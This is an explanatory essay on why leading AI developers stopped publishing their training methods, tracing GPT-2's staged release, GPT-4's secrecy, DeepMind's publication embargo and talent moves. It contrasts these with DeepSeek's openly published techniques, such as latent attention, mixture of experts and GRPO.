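Chinchilla's rule required almost no tacit knowledge and, like the secrets Toner described, fits in a sentence. Cottier used it as his example of an insight that leading developers might do better to keep to themselves. DeepMind's publication of the rule gave every competitor a way to match GPT-3 with about a third of the compute, and a lack of compute had held most of them back.

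## Why leading companies stopped publishing their methods

DeepMind published Chinchilla's rule in March 2022. A year later OpenAI presented GPT-4 without revealing its size, training compute or training method, and by 2025 DeepMind was also holding back papers that might help competitors. Competition explains most of this change, but when OpenAI held back its GPT-2 model in 2019, it cited the risk of misuse.

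### GPT-2's staged release

OpenAI announced GPT-2 with a paper describing the model, but released only the smallest of its four versions. It kept the larger versions, the training data and the training code. The announcement, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), warned that people could use the full model to mass-produce misleading news, spam and abuse, or to impersonate others. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted it wasn't sure it was right. It then released the other versions over nine months:

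| 2019 | Version released | What others were doing |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | – |
| May | 355 million | A Seattle team unveils Grover, a similar model, but keeps back the large versions |
| August | 774 million | Nvidia trains a GPT-2 model with 8.3 billion parameters |
| November | 1.5 billion | Other developers have already released larger models |

The delay gave outside researchers time to study the risks. In August OpenAI reported that 72 percent of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real articles from the *New York Times*. Software for detecting generated text was only 90 to 95 percent accurate, and OpenAI thought a usable detector would need an accuracy of at least 99.9 percent. A detector that wrongly flagged 5 percent of genuine posts would flag 50,000 of every million.

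The delay did little to stop others from building the same kind of model. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Two master's students at Brown University published their own version to show how easy it was. OpenAI had expected this and hoped only to limit who could release such a model at first and to give researchers time to discuss the matter. It partly succeeded, since Hugging Face and the Grover team also held back their largest models.

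OpenAI had withheld the finished GPT-2 model but published a paper explaining how it worked, so a competitor needed only labour and chips to copy it. OpenAI wrote in the announcement that the underlying innovations were so central to AI research that nobody could control them without slowing the whole field.

### Attackers and defenders

Commentators disagreed about the decision. The day after the announcement, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) argued for releasing the model, while The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended OpenAI for considering misuse first. Shevlane and Dafoe noted in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) that much of the argument came from computer security. In that field, a researcher who finds a flaw in a program usually warns its maker, waits a few weeks and then publishes.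 This helps defenders, because the maker can write a patch and send it to every user automatically.

Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that the same reasoning applies to AI, because AI misuse often exploits social habits that nobody can patch. Criminals had already used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive over the phone. The fraud worked because people recognise each other by voice, a habit they can't easily give up.

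The effect of publishing also depends on who reads the paper. The readers who gain most have the skill to use a new method but probably wouldn't have found it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this a "Goldilocks zone". In a made-up example, a leading company has a 95 percent chance of being able to use a published method and a 90 percent chance of finding it anyway, so publication improves its chances by only 5 percentage points. A skilled university group with chances of 70 and 10 percent gains 60 points.

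The scientific insight in a publication matters most to strong groups that were already close to it, while code helps those who would struggle to write their own, and trained weights help those who can't afford the training run. OpenAI published the GPT-2 paper but withheld the code and weights, which therefore held back weaker groups more than its main competitors.

Researchers often defend publication by saying that someone else will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe replied that if everyone reasons this way, everything gets published, so researchers should ask what policy they would want the whole field to follow. They tentatively concluded that publication would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of AI cases. They judged this from examples, without measurements, and left out other benefits of publishing, such as faster science and economic growth.

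Their argument is stronger for compute multipliers than for most AI research. A multiplier reduces the compute needed to train every kind of model, whether its purpose is harmful or harmless, so a paper describing one doesn't reveal a particular weakness that defenders could fix.

### Openness and the race

Two years before GPT-2, the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered a different danger in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*. He thought openness was probably good in the short term, because more people could use the best methods, but he worried about the last stage of a race to build AI far more capable than people. If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ mainly in chips and data, so more of them will be close to the front.

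Suppose a developer has finished such a system but needs six more months to make it safe. It can wait if it leads by a year, but if it leads by only a month, waiting lets a less careful competitor go first. A safety measure that makes the system run a hundred times slower poses the same problem. Bostrom concluded that openness about algorithms could leave developers without enough of a lead to take such precautions.

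Bostrom also warned that secrecy raises the chance that a small group ends up controlling advanced AI, because a single company is more likely to gain a huge advantage from an algorithmic breakthrough than from buying up most of the world's computing power. He reached no overall verdict, but he favoured openness about safety techniques and developers' goals.

His argument for secrecy holds only if the leader can keep its methods secret long enough to build a lead and is then willing to use up that lead working on safety.

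### What OpenAI left out about GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says that GPT-4 is a transformer trained on public and licensed data to predict the next token. OpenAI then fine-tuned it with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's ratings of answers guide the training. The company gave no further details of the architecture, model size, hardware, training compute, data or training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models".

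OpenAI did describe how it predicted some of GPT-4's results from much smaller models. Its engineers fitted a scaling law, L(C) = aC^b + c, to models that had each used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after the main run began, they used the formula to predict GPT-4's final loss, and the prediction was accurate. They also used models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict how often it would solve certain programming problems. Competitors could learn that scaling was still predictable. But the graphs show compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's, so they don't reveal the total, and OpenAI credited the result to new infrastructure and optimisation methods that it didn't explain.

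GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent on the MMLU exam questions, while the best language model from any other developer had scored 70.7 under similar conditions. Outsiders couldn't tell how much of the gap came from more compute and how much from better methods. Figures for GPT-4's training compute, including the one given earlier, are outside estimates.

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told Fortune (2023) that the main reason for secrecy was competition, because the company didn't want rivals to replicate GPT-4 quickly. He expected safety to become an important reason later, when models were capable enough to do serious harm. Sutskever had helped create AlexNet and GPT, both openly published, but he had changed his mind. "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong", he said of OpenAI's earlier openness, as quoted in Analytics India Magazine's *Stop Questioning OpenAI’s Open-Source Policy*.

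Companies had a commercial reason to stop publishing. Unlike Google in 2017, OpenAI sold access to its models, so anyone who could build an equivalent of GPT-4 could take its customers. Ahmed found that companies tended to publish their less valuable work, and after ChatGPT's success in late 2022, better ways of training language models were clearly valuable.

The change soon spread. In February 2024, Semafor reported that leading AI companies were asking staff to keep their results secret and, in some cases, to stop publishing papers. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) describes a later study, which found that the industry was withholding key information.

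### Compute multipliers as trade secrets

In American law, a trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Trade secrecy suits a compute multiplier better than a patent, which requires publication and is hard to enforce inside a competitor's data centre. But it gives no protection against someone who discovers the method independently.

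Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in August 2023 that Anthropic shares each compute multiplier only with staff who need to know about it. Very few people could therefore leak all of them, though more could leak one. He compared this to the way intelligence agencies divide up their secrets.

Limiting what each employee knows reduces how much one person can leak. An employee who knows two 1.2x multipliers can give a competitor only a 1.44x gain, even if the company's full set comes to 10x. But researchers can't build on an idea they haven't heard of, and the people who assemble the final training run need to know nearly everything.

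Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that such precautions were far too weak. He estimated that better algorithms raise effective compute by about half an order of magnitude a year, or 3.2x. After t years the accumulated gain is

10^(0.5t)

which is 10x after two years and 100x after four. On these figures, a government that stole two years' worth of American insights would gain as much as if it had ten times as many chips. Aschenbrenner thought China could obtain them easily, and wanted security closer to that of a military programme.

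The calculation gives the maximum value of a leak because it assumes that the recipient would otherwise have learned nothing in the meantime. If China's developers could double their own efficiency each year, they would reach 4x in two years without stealing anything, and the leak would multiply that by 2.5. The gain would be smaller if some of the stolen methods overlapped with their own or worked only at a scale they couldn't afford. Even so, a few pages of leaked notes could be as useful as having 2.5 times as many chips, which would be a large gain.

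### DeepMind's embargo

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. The report, excerpted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), was based on interviews with seven current and former staff. "Strategic" papers on generative AI now had to wait six months, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper deserved publication. One of the staff interviewed said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now."

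At Aschenbrenner's estimated pace of progress, a six-month lead in every method would be equivalent to having 10^0.25, or about 1.8, times as much computing power. DeepMind's embargo would give the company a much smaller advantage, because it covers only some papers and competitors make their own discoveries. Outsiders can read an embargoed paper once the embargo ends, so they lose more when a paper never gets through the review.

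Three former researchers said that DeepMind was also reluctant to publish work that made Google's Gemini models look worse than their competitors. That reluctance is unrelated to protecting compute multipliers, because a paper exposing a weakness in Gemini may be useful to customers and safety researchers even if it contains no method worth copying. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and had updated its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the field.

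### How much AI startups publish

In a July 2026 study, John Ioannidis of Stanford University and colleagues searched for papers from all 317 AI startups that had been worth more than $1 billion at some time between 1998 and 2025. They counted a paper only if a company employee was its first or corresponding author, which usually indicates a leading role.

许 found 2,077 papers by startups, of which 1,389 had been peer reviewed and 688 were preprints. More than half of the startups had published none. The top 5 percent received over 90 percent of the citations, and OpenAI alone received nearly 40 percent. Publishing was rare even at OpenAI, which had about 4,500 employees but only eight people who had led five or more of the papers. In 2025, the startups published about one in a thousand of all AI papers.

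These figures understate what the industry discloses. The study covers only startups, so it leaves out Google and Meta, two of the largest publishers of AI research. It also leaves out blog posts and technical reports, where many companies now describe their models. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face pointed out that startups work too fast to wait months for peer review. Ghosh thinks where a company publishes matters less than whether it releases enough code, data or weights for others to check its work and build on it.

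OpenAI's share of citations is also a poor guide to its present openness, because citations accumulate over time and so favour papers from the years when it still published its methods. And a low count doesn't show that a company has become secretive, since a startup whose product runs on someone else's model may never have had a training method to publish. The study is good evidence that few highly valued startups contribute to the scientific literature. The GPT-4 report and the accounts of DeepMind's staff are better evidence that leading developers stopped publishing methods they would once have shared.

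### Whether secrets last

#### Staff who change jobs

Zeki Data, a British company, used public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten AI companies. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reported the results in August 2026. Of the people who had left DeepMind in the previous 12 months, 25 percent went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI, so at least 60 percent joined a direct competitor. One of them was Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer whom Google had brought back in 2024. He was co-leading Gemini when he left for OpenAI in June 2026.

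Job moves don't show what knowledge the leavers took with them. Only about a fifth of the leavers specialised in language models or systems that combine text with images and sound, so many may have known little about how DeepMind trains Gemini. DeepMind was also hiring about two people for every one who left, and some of the new hires presumably brought other companies' ideas.

Secrecy may drive people away. DeepMind's hiring advantage shrank while it was tightening its publication rules, and Zeki's researchers suggested that the rules had made it less attractive to scientists. Current and former staff gave Nolan other reasons for the departures, including better pay elsewhere and shares in companies about to go public. The moves to OpenAI and Anthropic also count against Zeki's explanation, because both companies keep their methods secret too, and researchers who mainly wanted to publish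 would have had better choices.

Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* describes the leading companies as a single ecosystem whose members hire from the same small pool of researchers and even invest in each other. Many of them are based in California, where employers generally can't stop a departing employee from joining a competitor.

#### The courts

Companies can sue over stolen trade secrets. Apple is suing OpenAI, where more than 400 former Apple employees work, alleging that OpenAI used Apple's internal codenames to get confidential information out of job applicants. In 2025 Elon Musk's xAI sued a former engineer and then OpenAI, alleging that departing staff had taken xAI's secrets.

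Such cases are easiest to prove when someone has copied files. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer who had uploaded confidential files to a personal account, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres. A researcher can pass on an idea that fits in a sentence without leaving such evidence, and one who remembers that an approach failed can save a new employer months without disclosing anything. Lawsuits probably discourage wholesale theft more than they stop this kind of leak.

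The companies also worry about outsiders they invite in. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) describes negotiations between the leading companies and independent safety reviewers who would work inside them. Anthropic and OpenAI feared that the reviewers might carry secrets to competitors. Proposals included having company staff watch the reviewers and barring them from working at two laboratories at once.

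#### Independent discovery

GPT-4 offers a rough test of how long secrecy can protect a lead. OpenAI released it in March 2023 without disclosing its methods. A year later, Claude 3 Opus, from the much younger company Anthropic, scored 86.8 percent on MMLU, slightly above GPT-4's original score. OpenAI's secrecy therefore didn't give it a lasting lead, although Anthropic had the advantage of being founded by former OpenAI employees and may have reached its score by quite different methods.

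Secrecy may even make independent discovery more common. If Huang is right that teams close to a discovery stop when someone else publishes it, they will keep going once companies stop publishing. Several companies may then pay separately for the same experiments, and the first company's lead lasts only until the next one succeeds. OpenAI had its method for training its first reasoning model to itself for only about four months before DeepSeek openly released R1, a comparable model.

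AI agents now do part of the companies' research, so they could shorten such leads further. Willison (2026) quotes the mathematician Terence Tao's warning that a rumour of someone working on a problem can set off a massive AI-powered effort to solve it first. Tao feared that researchers would stop sharing promising directions, reversing centuries of open science.

The same could happen with compute multipliers, but testing them takes more computing power than checking a proof, because an agent has to train models to find out whether a new training method works. A 1.2x multiplier is hard to distinguish from chance in a small experiment, and a scale-dependent insight may not show up in small experiments at all. Agents should therefore first rediscover large improvements that take little computing power to test. Companies with the most chips can best use agents this way, so secrecy may still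 keep methods from small developers after it has stopped keeping them from large ones.

### The case for secrecy

DeepMind trained over 400 models to find the Chinchilla rule, and once it published the rule, any competitor could use it for free. Economists have long argued that companies will spend less on research if others can copy the results immediately. AI research has become expensive enough for this to matter, and a company that must raise billions from investors needs to show them that it has some advantage over its competitors.

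Bostrom listed reasons why companies would do research even without secrecy. Copying takes time, so the inventor gets a head start. Doing original research also keeps staff skilled enough to understand other people's. And a company can profit from something else that its invention makes more valuable, as a mining company with a new way of extracting ore profits from its own deposits even if competitors copy the method. Google had a lot to gain in this way in 2017, because it had its own data centres and billions of users. OpenAI and Anthropic have less to gain, because the model is most of what they sell, so they have a strong commercial reason to keep their methods secret.

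The argument that openness discourages investment is weaker when applied to the public interest. Bostrom noted that even if openness made companies invest slightly less, society could still benefit overall because more people could use each discovery. A large fall in investment would reverse that conclusion. The open research of the 2010s attracted a great deal of money, but the companies paying for it had other income, so it is not a reliable guide to what today's developers would do.

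Supporters of secrecy also argue that it slows the spread of dangerous capabilities. This is most convincing for developers who could use a powerful method but would not soon find it themselves. It is less convincing for the leading companies, which recruit each other's staff and catch up within months. That leaves little time for the careful pause that Bostrom had in mind, and a company under commercial pressure may instead use any lead to build something more capable. Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told a newspaper that both published and secret research could speed up the development of models that cause serious harm.

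### The case for openness

Published methods let outsiders check a company's claims. Ioannidis studied AI startups because of an earlier case. In 2015 he pointed out the lack of peer-reviewed research from Theranos, a blood-testing company that later proved to be a fraud. Anyone can test a chatbot, so an AI company can't easily fake its main product as Theranos did. But unless outsiders know how a company trained its model, they can't judge how much energy the training used or whether it might have introduced a hidden fault.

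Companies reply that they can show such details to a few trusted reviewers without giving them to competitors. OpenAI promised something like this in the GPT-4 report. The arrangement can work only if reviewers are free to publish unwelcome findings. According to Stan's account, both OpenAI and Anthropic were still seeking strict control over publication in early October 2026. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove secret details and that reviewers could disclose any large cuts it made. Anthropic said its existing reviewers decided for themselves what to publish, though it kept a right to approve reports from new reviewers.

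Publishing methods also helps train newcomers. In the 2010s, students could learn from the companies' papers. Universities can't teach methods that are kept secret, so people can learn them only by getting a job at one of a few companies. Those companies do train their recruits, and newcomers can still learn a great deal from other developers' papers.

Publishing a method lets more people search for improvements. OpenAI built GPT on Google's transformer, and Google took only four months to build BERT on ideas from GPT. If each company had imposed a six-month embargo, those two steps would have taken a year longer in total. Secrecy also favours large organisations. Suppose progress requires three separate insights, and a laboratory with twice the staff is twice as likely to find each one. The larger laboratory is eight times as likely to succeed if each laboratory must find all three alone,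 but only twice as likely if the first two are public.

Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian startup Iris.ai, made a similar case against DeepMind's restrictions in The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). She doubted that DeepMind would release something as important as AlphaFold so readily under the new rules. AlphaFold is not the best example, since the embargo was for generative AI papers that might help Google's competitors, and a protein model poses little threat to Gemini. The restrictions are more likely to hold back a paper like the one that introduced the transformer.

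One compromise is to share safety work freely and be more cautious about the rest. This fits Bostrom's view that openness about algorithms would make the AI race closer, while openness about safety techniques would probably do good. OpenAI likewise predicted in its 2018 Charter that it would publish less of its research but share more on safety. However, safety work is hard to separate from the rest. Researchers developed RLHF partly as a safety technique, to make AI systems do what people want. It also turned language models into popular chatbots, and their success gave companies their strongest reason to stop publishing.

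## DeepSeek and the open publication of methods in China

In December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek described in detail how it had trained a model close to those of the leading American companies, which had by then stopped explaining their methods. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) covers the architecture, the number formats, the arrangement of the chips and the learning rate at each stage. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons step by step, and published that method too.

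In *DeepSeek*, testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, Allen (2025) says that DeepSeek's parent company, High-Flyer, is a trading firm that already had AI chips and engineers skilled at using them efficiently. Because High-Flyer made its money from trading, DeepSeek could afford to give its methods away, much as Google could in 2017. Trading income can't be the whole explanation, since Zhipu AI and Moonshot AI, which sell access to their models, also publish detailed reports.

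DeepSeek published its methods for training V3 and disclosed that it used 14.8 trillion tokens, but not which texts they came from. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and found that none came with a full description of how its training data was assembled.

### Latent attention

When a model writes, each new token attends to all the earlier ones. The software keeps their keys and values in a key-value cache in memory to avoid recalculating them. V3 has 128 attention heads. Ordinarily each head would store a 128-number key and a 128-number value, for a total across all heads of 32,768 numbers per token in every layer.

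Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced with its V2 model in May 2024, stores a short summary instead:

c = W₁h

k = W₂c and v = W₃c

Here h is the token's list of 7,168 numbers and c is a compressed list of 512. The learned matrices W₂ and W₃ turn c back into keys and values for all the heads. Another 64 numbers encode word order, so the cache holds 576 numbers per token in each layer, 57 times fewer than before. With V3's 61 layers and two bytes per number, the cache for a text of 128,000 tokens shrinks from about 512 gigabytes to 9. For comparison, one of DeepSeek's chips has 80 gigabytes of memory.

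The saving from latent attention depends on the algorithm it is compared with. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) reports that it shrinks the cache by up to 93.3 percent, or about 15-fold. Many developers had already reduced the cache by letting groups of heads share keys and values. Latent attention's cache is only 3.6 times smaller than that of one such design, which stores 2,048 numbers.

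Latent attention saves memory and makes a model cheaper to run, but it saves hardly any training compute and can require more arithmetic. *GLM-5* (2026), a report by Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, notes that a model with latent attention compares lists of 576 numbers when generating text, where the usual design compares lists of 128. The extra arithmetic is often worthwhile because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory.

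### Many small experts

In an ordinary transformer, every token passes through the whole feed-forward network of each layer. A mixture of experts divides that network into smaller ones, called experts, and uses only a few for each token. Google researchers had built such a translation system by 2017. In all but its first three layers, V3 has 256 experts to choose from, plus one that processes every token:

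1. The model scores each expert by comparing the token's numbers with a learned list for that expert.
2. It picks the eight experts with the highest scores.
3. It adds up their outputs, giving more weight to higher scores.

V3 therefore uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token. By the rule of thumb, training took 6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²), or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A model that used every parameter for every token would have taken 18 times as much compute to train, but it would also have performed better, so the compute multiplier is less than 18.

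Small experts allow more combinations. DeepSeek's model picks eight of 256 experts for each token, which gives about 4 × 10¹⁴ possible combinations. If every four experts were merged into one and the model picked two of the resulting 64, the compute and the number of parameters would be the same, but there would be only 2,016 combinations. Having more combinations lets the model fit the experts more closely to each token.

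A few popular experts can end up with most of the tokens, leaving the chips that hold the others idle. The usual remedy adds a penalty for imbalance to the loss, but the penalty also interferes with learning. DeepSeek instead adds a small number to each expert's score when choosing experts, and after every training step it lowers that number for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones. In a test on a 229-billion-parameter model, replacing the penalty with this method raised the score on a set of programming problems from 40.2 to 46.3 but lowered it on the MMLU exam questions from 68.3 to 67.2.

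A mixture of experts reduces the compute needed to train a model and to generate each token, but the whole model must still fit in memory. Even at one byte per parameter, V3 would fill the memory of more than eight of DeepSeek's chips.

The best comparison in the V3 report is with Meta's Llama 3.1, a model from July 2024 that uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token. Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly the same amount as V3, so training it took roughly 11 times as much compute as training V3. Llama was slightly better at predicting a standard collection of text, but V3 scored higher on most of the other tests. V3's mixture-of-experts design accounts for only part of the factor of 11, which also reflects better data and other improvements.

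### Eight-bit arithmetic

Developers usually train models with 16-bit numbers. DeepSeek did most of V3's multiplications with 8-bit numbers, which in theory doubles their speed and saves memory. It kept the more sensitive steps, including attention and the choice of experts, at higher precision, so the actual speedup was smaller.

An 8-bit format can represent only a narrow range of sizes, so software must scale numbers to fit. If a large set of numbers shares one scale, a single extreme value pushes the rest towards zero. To limit this effect, DeepSeek gave each group of 128 numbers in the data passing through the model its own scale. It also found that its chips lost accuracy, by nearly 2 percent in one test, when adding up long lists of 8-bit products. It therefore moved the running totals to a more precise format after every 128 products.

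In trial runs of about a trillion tokens, the loss stayed within 0.25 percent of the loss with 16-bit numbers. Loss falls slowly with added compute on the scaling curve that Kaplan and colleagues measured, so recovering 0.25 percent would take about 5 percent more compute, which is small compared with the gain in speed.

8-bit arithmetic makes each operation faster but doesn't change the number of operations, so it isn't a compute multiplier in the strict sense. DeepSeek's software for sending data between chips while they calculate doesn't change the number of operations either, but without it, V3's chips would have spent about as much time communicating as computing.

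### What $5.576 million paid for

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips in about two months and multiplied the hours by an assumed rental price of $2:

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

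The V3 report states that the total leaves out earlier research and trial runs on architectures, algorithms and data. The total also excludes salaries. DeepSeek's breakdown includes 5,000 hours for the training after pretraining, although Allen told Congress that the total omitted it. Those hours apparently don't cover an earlier reasoning model whose outputs DeepSeek used to improve V3.

The company's total spending was far larger. The consulting firm SemiAnalysis, relying on anonymous sources, estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the same generation and had spent $1.63 billion on servers. If so, V3's cluster had about 4 percent of their chips. It is reasonable to compare the $5.576 million with the cost of another company's final training run, but not with what American companies spend on research, staff and data centres.

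### Was V3 ahead of the trend?

Amodei argued that V3 was about as cheap as anyone should have expected. He guessed that the cost of a given level of performance was falling about fourfold a year. He also judged V3 to be about twofold worse on the scaling curve than leading American models developed a year earlier, meaning that half the compute used for those models would have been enough to match it. The two factors multiply to eight, so by his estimates V3 should have cost about an eighth as much as those models.

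The American model he knew best was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which cost "a few $10M's to train". By his own account, it was 7 to 10 months older than V3, not a full year. The table shows what it should have cost under different assumptions, using DeepSeek's figure and the middle of that range:

| Yearly fall in cost | Age difference | V3 worse by | Expected cost ratio | Implied cost of the older model |
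|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4x | 12 months | 2x | 8 | $45 million |
| 4x | 8.5 months | 2x | 5.3 | $30 million |
| 4x | 8.5 months | 1x | 2.7 | $15 million |
| 1.68x | 8.5 months | 2x | 2.9 | $16 million |

The first two rows fit a cost of a few tens of millions of dollars. The third row covers the case where V3 is as good as Claude, and the fourth covers the case where costs fall at the slower rate that Amodei's team at OpenAI published in 2020 for algorithms alone. In both cases, if Claude cost $30 million, V3 would have cost about half what the trend predicts.

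The argument therefore depends on two numbers that Amodei estimated without showing his data, and he runs a competitor of DeepSeek. In DeepSeek's tests, V3 performed about as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet on many standard benchmarks, while Amodei found Claude much better at practical programming. His conclusion is plausible. The evidence rules out the popular claim that V3 was a hundred times more efficient than American models, but V3 may still have been modestly ahead of the trend.

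V3 looks like a large advance over Llama 3.1, with an 11-fold reduction in training compute in five months. Llama was the best open-weight reference available, but it may have been much less efficient than the closed models of the time. Allen told Congress that some of DeepSeek's improvements were new, while others were already known to American companies, which had not disclosed them. The public saw both kinds for the first time and took them all for inventions. If Allen is right, DeepSeek independently discovered some methods that American companies had kept secret, and then published them.

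### R1 as a test of secrecy

OpenAI announced o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. The company said that reinforcement learning had taught the model to work through problems in steps, and that its answers improved when it had longer to think. But OpenAI didn't publish the training method, and it hid the model's full reasoning from users. DeepSeek released R1, which achieved similar results, 130 days after the announcement, along with the trained parameters and a paper explaining the training method.

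DeepSeek published its main algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), before o1 came out, in a February 2024 paper on mathematical reasoning. The contributor list in Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), *DeepSeek-R1*, credits Junxiao Song with proposing GRPO and introducing simple rule-based rewards for mathematics.

#### How GRPO works

Training for one question goes as follows:

1. The model writes a group of answers to the same question.
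2. A program gives each answer a reward. In mathematics it compares the result with the known answer, and in programming it runs the code. It also rewards the model for keeping its reasoning separate from its final answer.
3. The software compares each reward with the group's average: Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation.
4. It adjusts the parameters to make answers with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely.

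Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are correct. The correct answers earn a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, so the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct answer gets A = (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.58. Every token in an answer is given that answer's value of A, so the method works without scoring individual steps.

The quantity the software tries to raise, averaged over the tokens of all the answers, is

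min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A) − βD

where ρ is a token's new probability divided by its old one. The clip function removes the incentive to push ρ far from 1 in a single update, and D measures how far the model has drifted from a reference version. The constants ε and β set the strength of these two brakes.

PPO, the older algorithm on which GRPO is based, trains a second network, often as large as the model itself, to predict the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves memory and computation during this stage. But if all eight answers are right or all are wrong, every A is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

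#### From R1-Zero to R1

DeepSeek first applied GRPO directly to the pretrained version of V3, without showing it any worked solutions. The resulting model, R1-Zero, learned to check its work and try other approaches. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) notes that R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and switched between languages.

To fix this, DeepSeek trained R1 in four stages, summarised in the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated). The developers first fine-tuned the model on a small set of readable solutions, then used GRPO with an extra reward for staying in one language. Third, they had that model write many answers, kept the best, added other material and fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples. Finally, they ran another round of reinforcement learning that added rewards for being helpful and safe.

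DeepSeek also published two failed approaches. It had tried training a separate model to grade each step of the reasoning, and searching through a tree of possible solutions, as game-playing programs do. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) includes both failures in its reconstruction of the project. Such tacit knowledge usually spreads only when the people who have it move to other labs.

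#### What the test showed

The first competitors didn't need publication to catch up. On the day DeepSeek released R1, Moonshot AI announced Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model of similar strength trained with a different algorithm. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. OpenAI's announcement of o1 had probably helped both companies by showing that the approach worked, as GPT-3 had helped Google and DeepMind.

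Reasoning training was unusually hard to keep secret because, as Amodei pointed out, it was still cheap enough for several companies with a strong pretrained model to do. A method that cost $1 billion to test would have been harder to rediscover.

Publication made more difference to everyone else. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, an early 2025 analysis of American AI policy, credits R1 with opening reasoning models to developers worldwide. Within months, developers were using GRPO and correcting its faults. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes two of the revisions. Dr. GRPO stops dividing by the standard deviation, because doing so gives too much weight to questions that are very easy or very hard. DAPO leaves out questions that every answer in the group gets wrong, and loosens the limit on how much the probability of a promising token can rise.

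### Three methods on the move

Developers' own reports show how GRPO, latent attention and the Muon optimiser spread:

| Method | First public | Later users |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | DeepSeek's mathematics paper, February 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025; Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus, April 2025; Alibaba's Qwen3, May 2025; Mistral's Magistral, June 2025; DeepSeek-V4, April 2026 |
| Latent attention | DeepSeek-V2, May 2024 | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024; Moonshot's Kimi K2, July 2025; Mistral Large 3, December 2025; Zhipu's GLM-5, February 2026 |
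| Muon | Keller Jordan's blog post, December 2024 | Moonshot's Moonlight, February 2025; Kimi K2 and Zhipu's GLM-4.5, July 2025; GLM-5, February 2026; DeepSeek-V4, April 2026 |

The table includes only companies that disclose their methods. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google may use all three methods or none, so the table can't show how far the methods have spread among the leading closed developers.

#### Muon

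Jordan, an American researcher, published Muon as a blog post with code. It replaces Adam for most of a model's parameters. Unlike Adam, it treats each matrix of parameters as a whole. In ordinary training, a few directions usually dominate the proposed change to a matrix. Muon makes all of them about equally strong by repeating this calculation five times:

X ← 3.4445X − 4.7750(XXᵀ)X + 2.0315(XXᵀ)²X

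X is the proposed change, scaled down beforehand. If its strength is 1 in one direction and 0.1 in another, these become about 0.70 and 0.71. Rare but useful patterns in the data can therefore influence the model sooner.

Moonshot AI tested the idea at larger scale within about two months. According to *MuonAll* (2025), Moonshot's two main changes were to shrink the parameters slightly at each step, as developers already did with Adam, and to adjust the size of the updates. Moonshot used the modified method to train Moonlight, a 16-billion-parameter model, on 5.7 trillion tokens, and released the model.

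Estimates of Muon's compute multiplier vary widely. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) reports that Moonshot's study found a multiplier of about 2x over Adam, and adds that Muon needs half as much memory for its running averages. *Muon* (2025), a study that combined the optimizer with latent attention and experts, found that it needed 48 to 52 percent of Adam's FLOP. But *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) reports that Muon saved only 10 to 15 percent of the training text, a multiplier of less than 1.2x. That paper came from Essential AI, an American company co-founded by Ashish Vaswani of the original transformer team.

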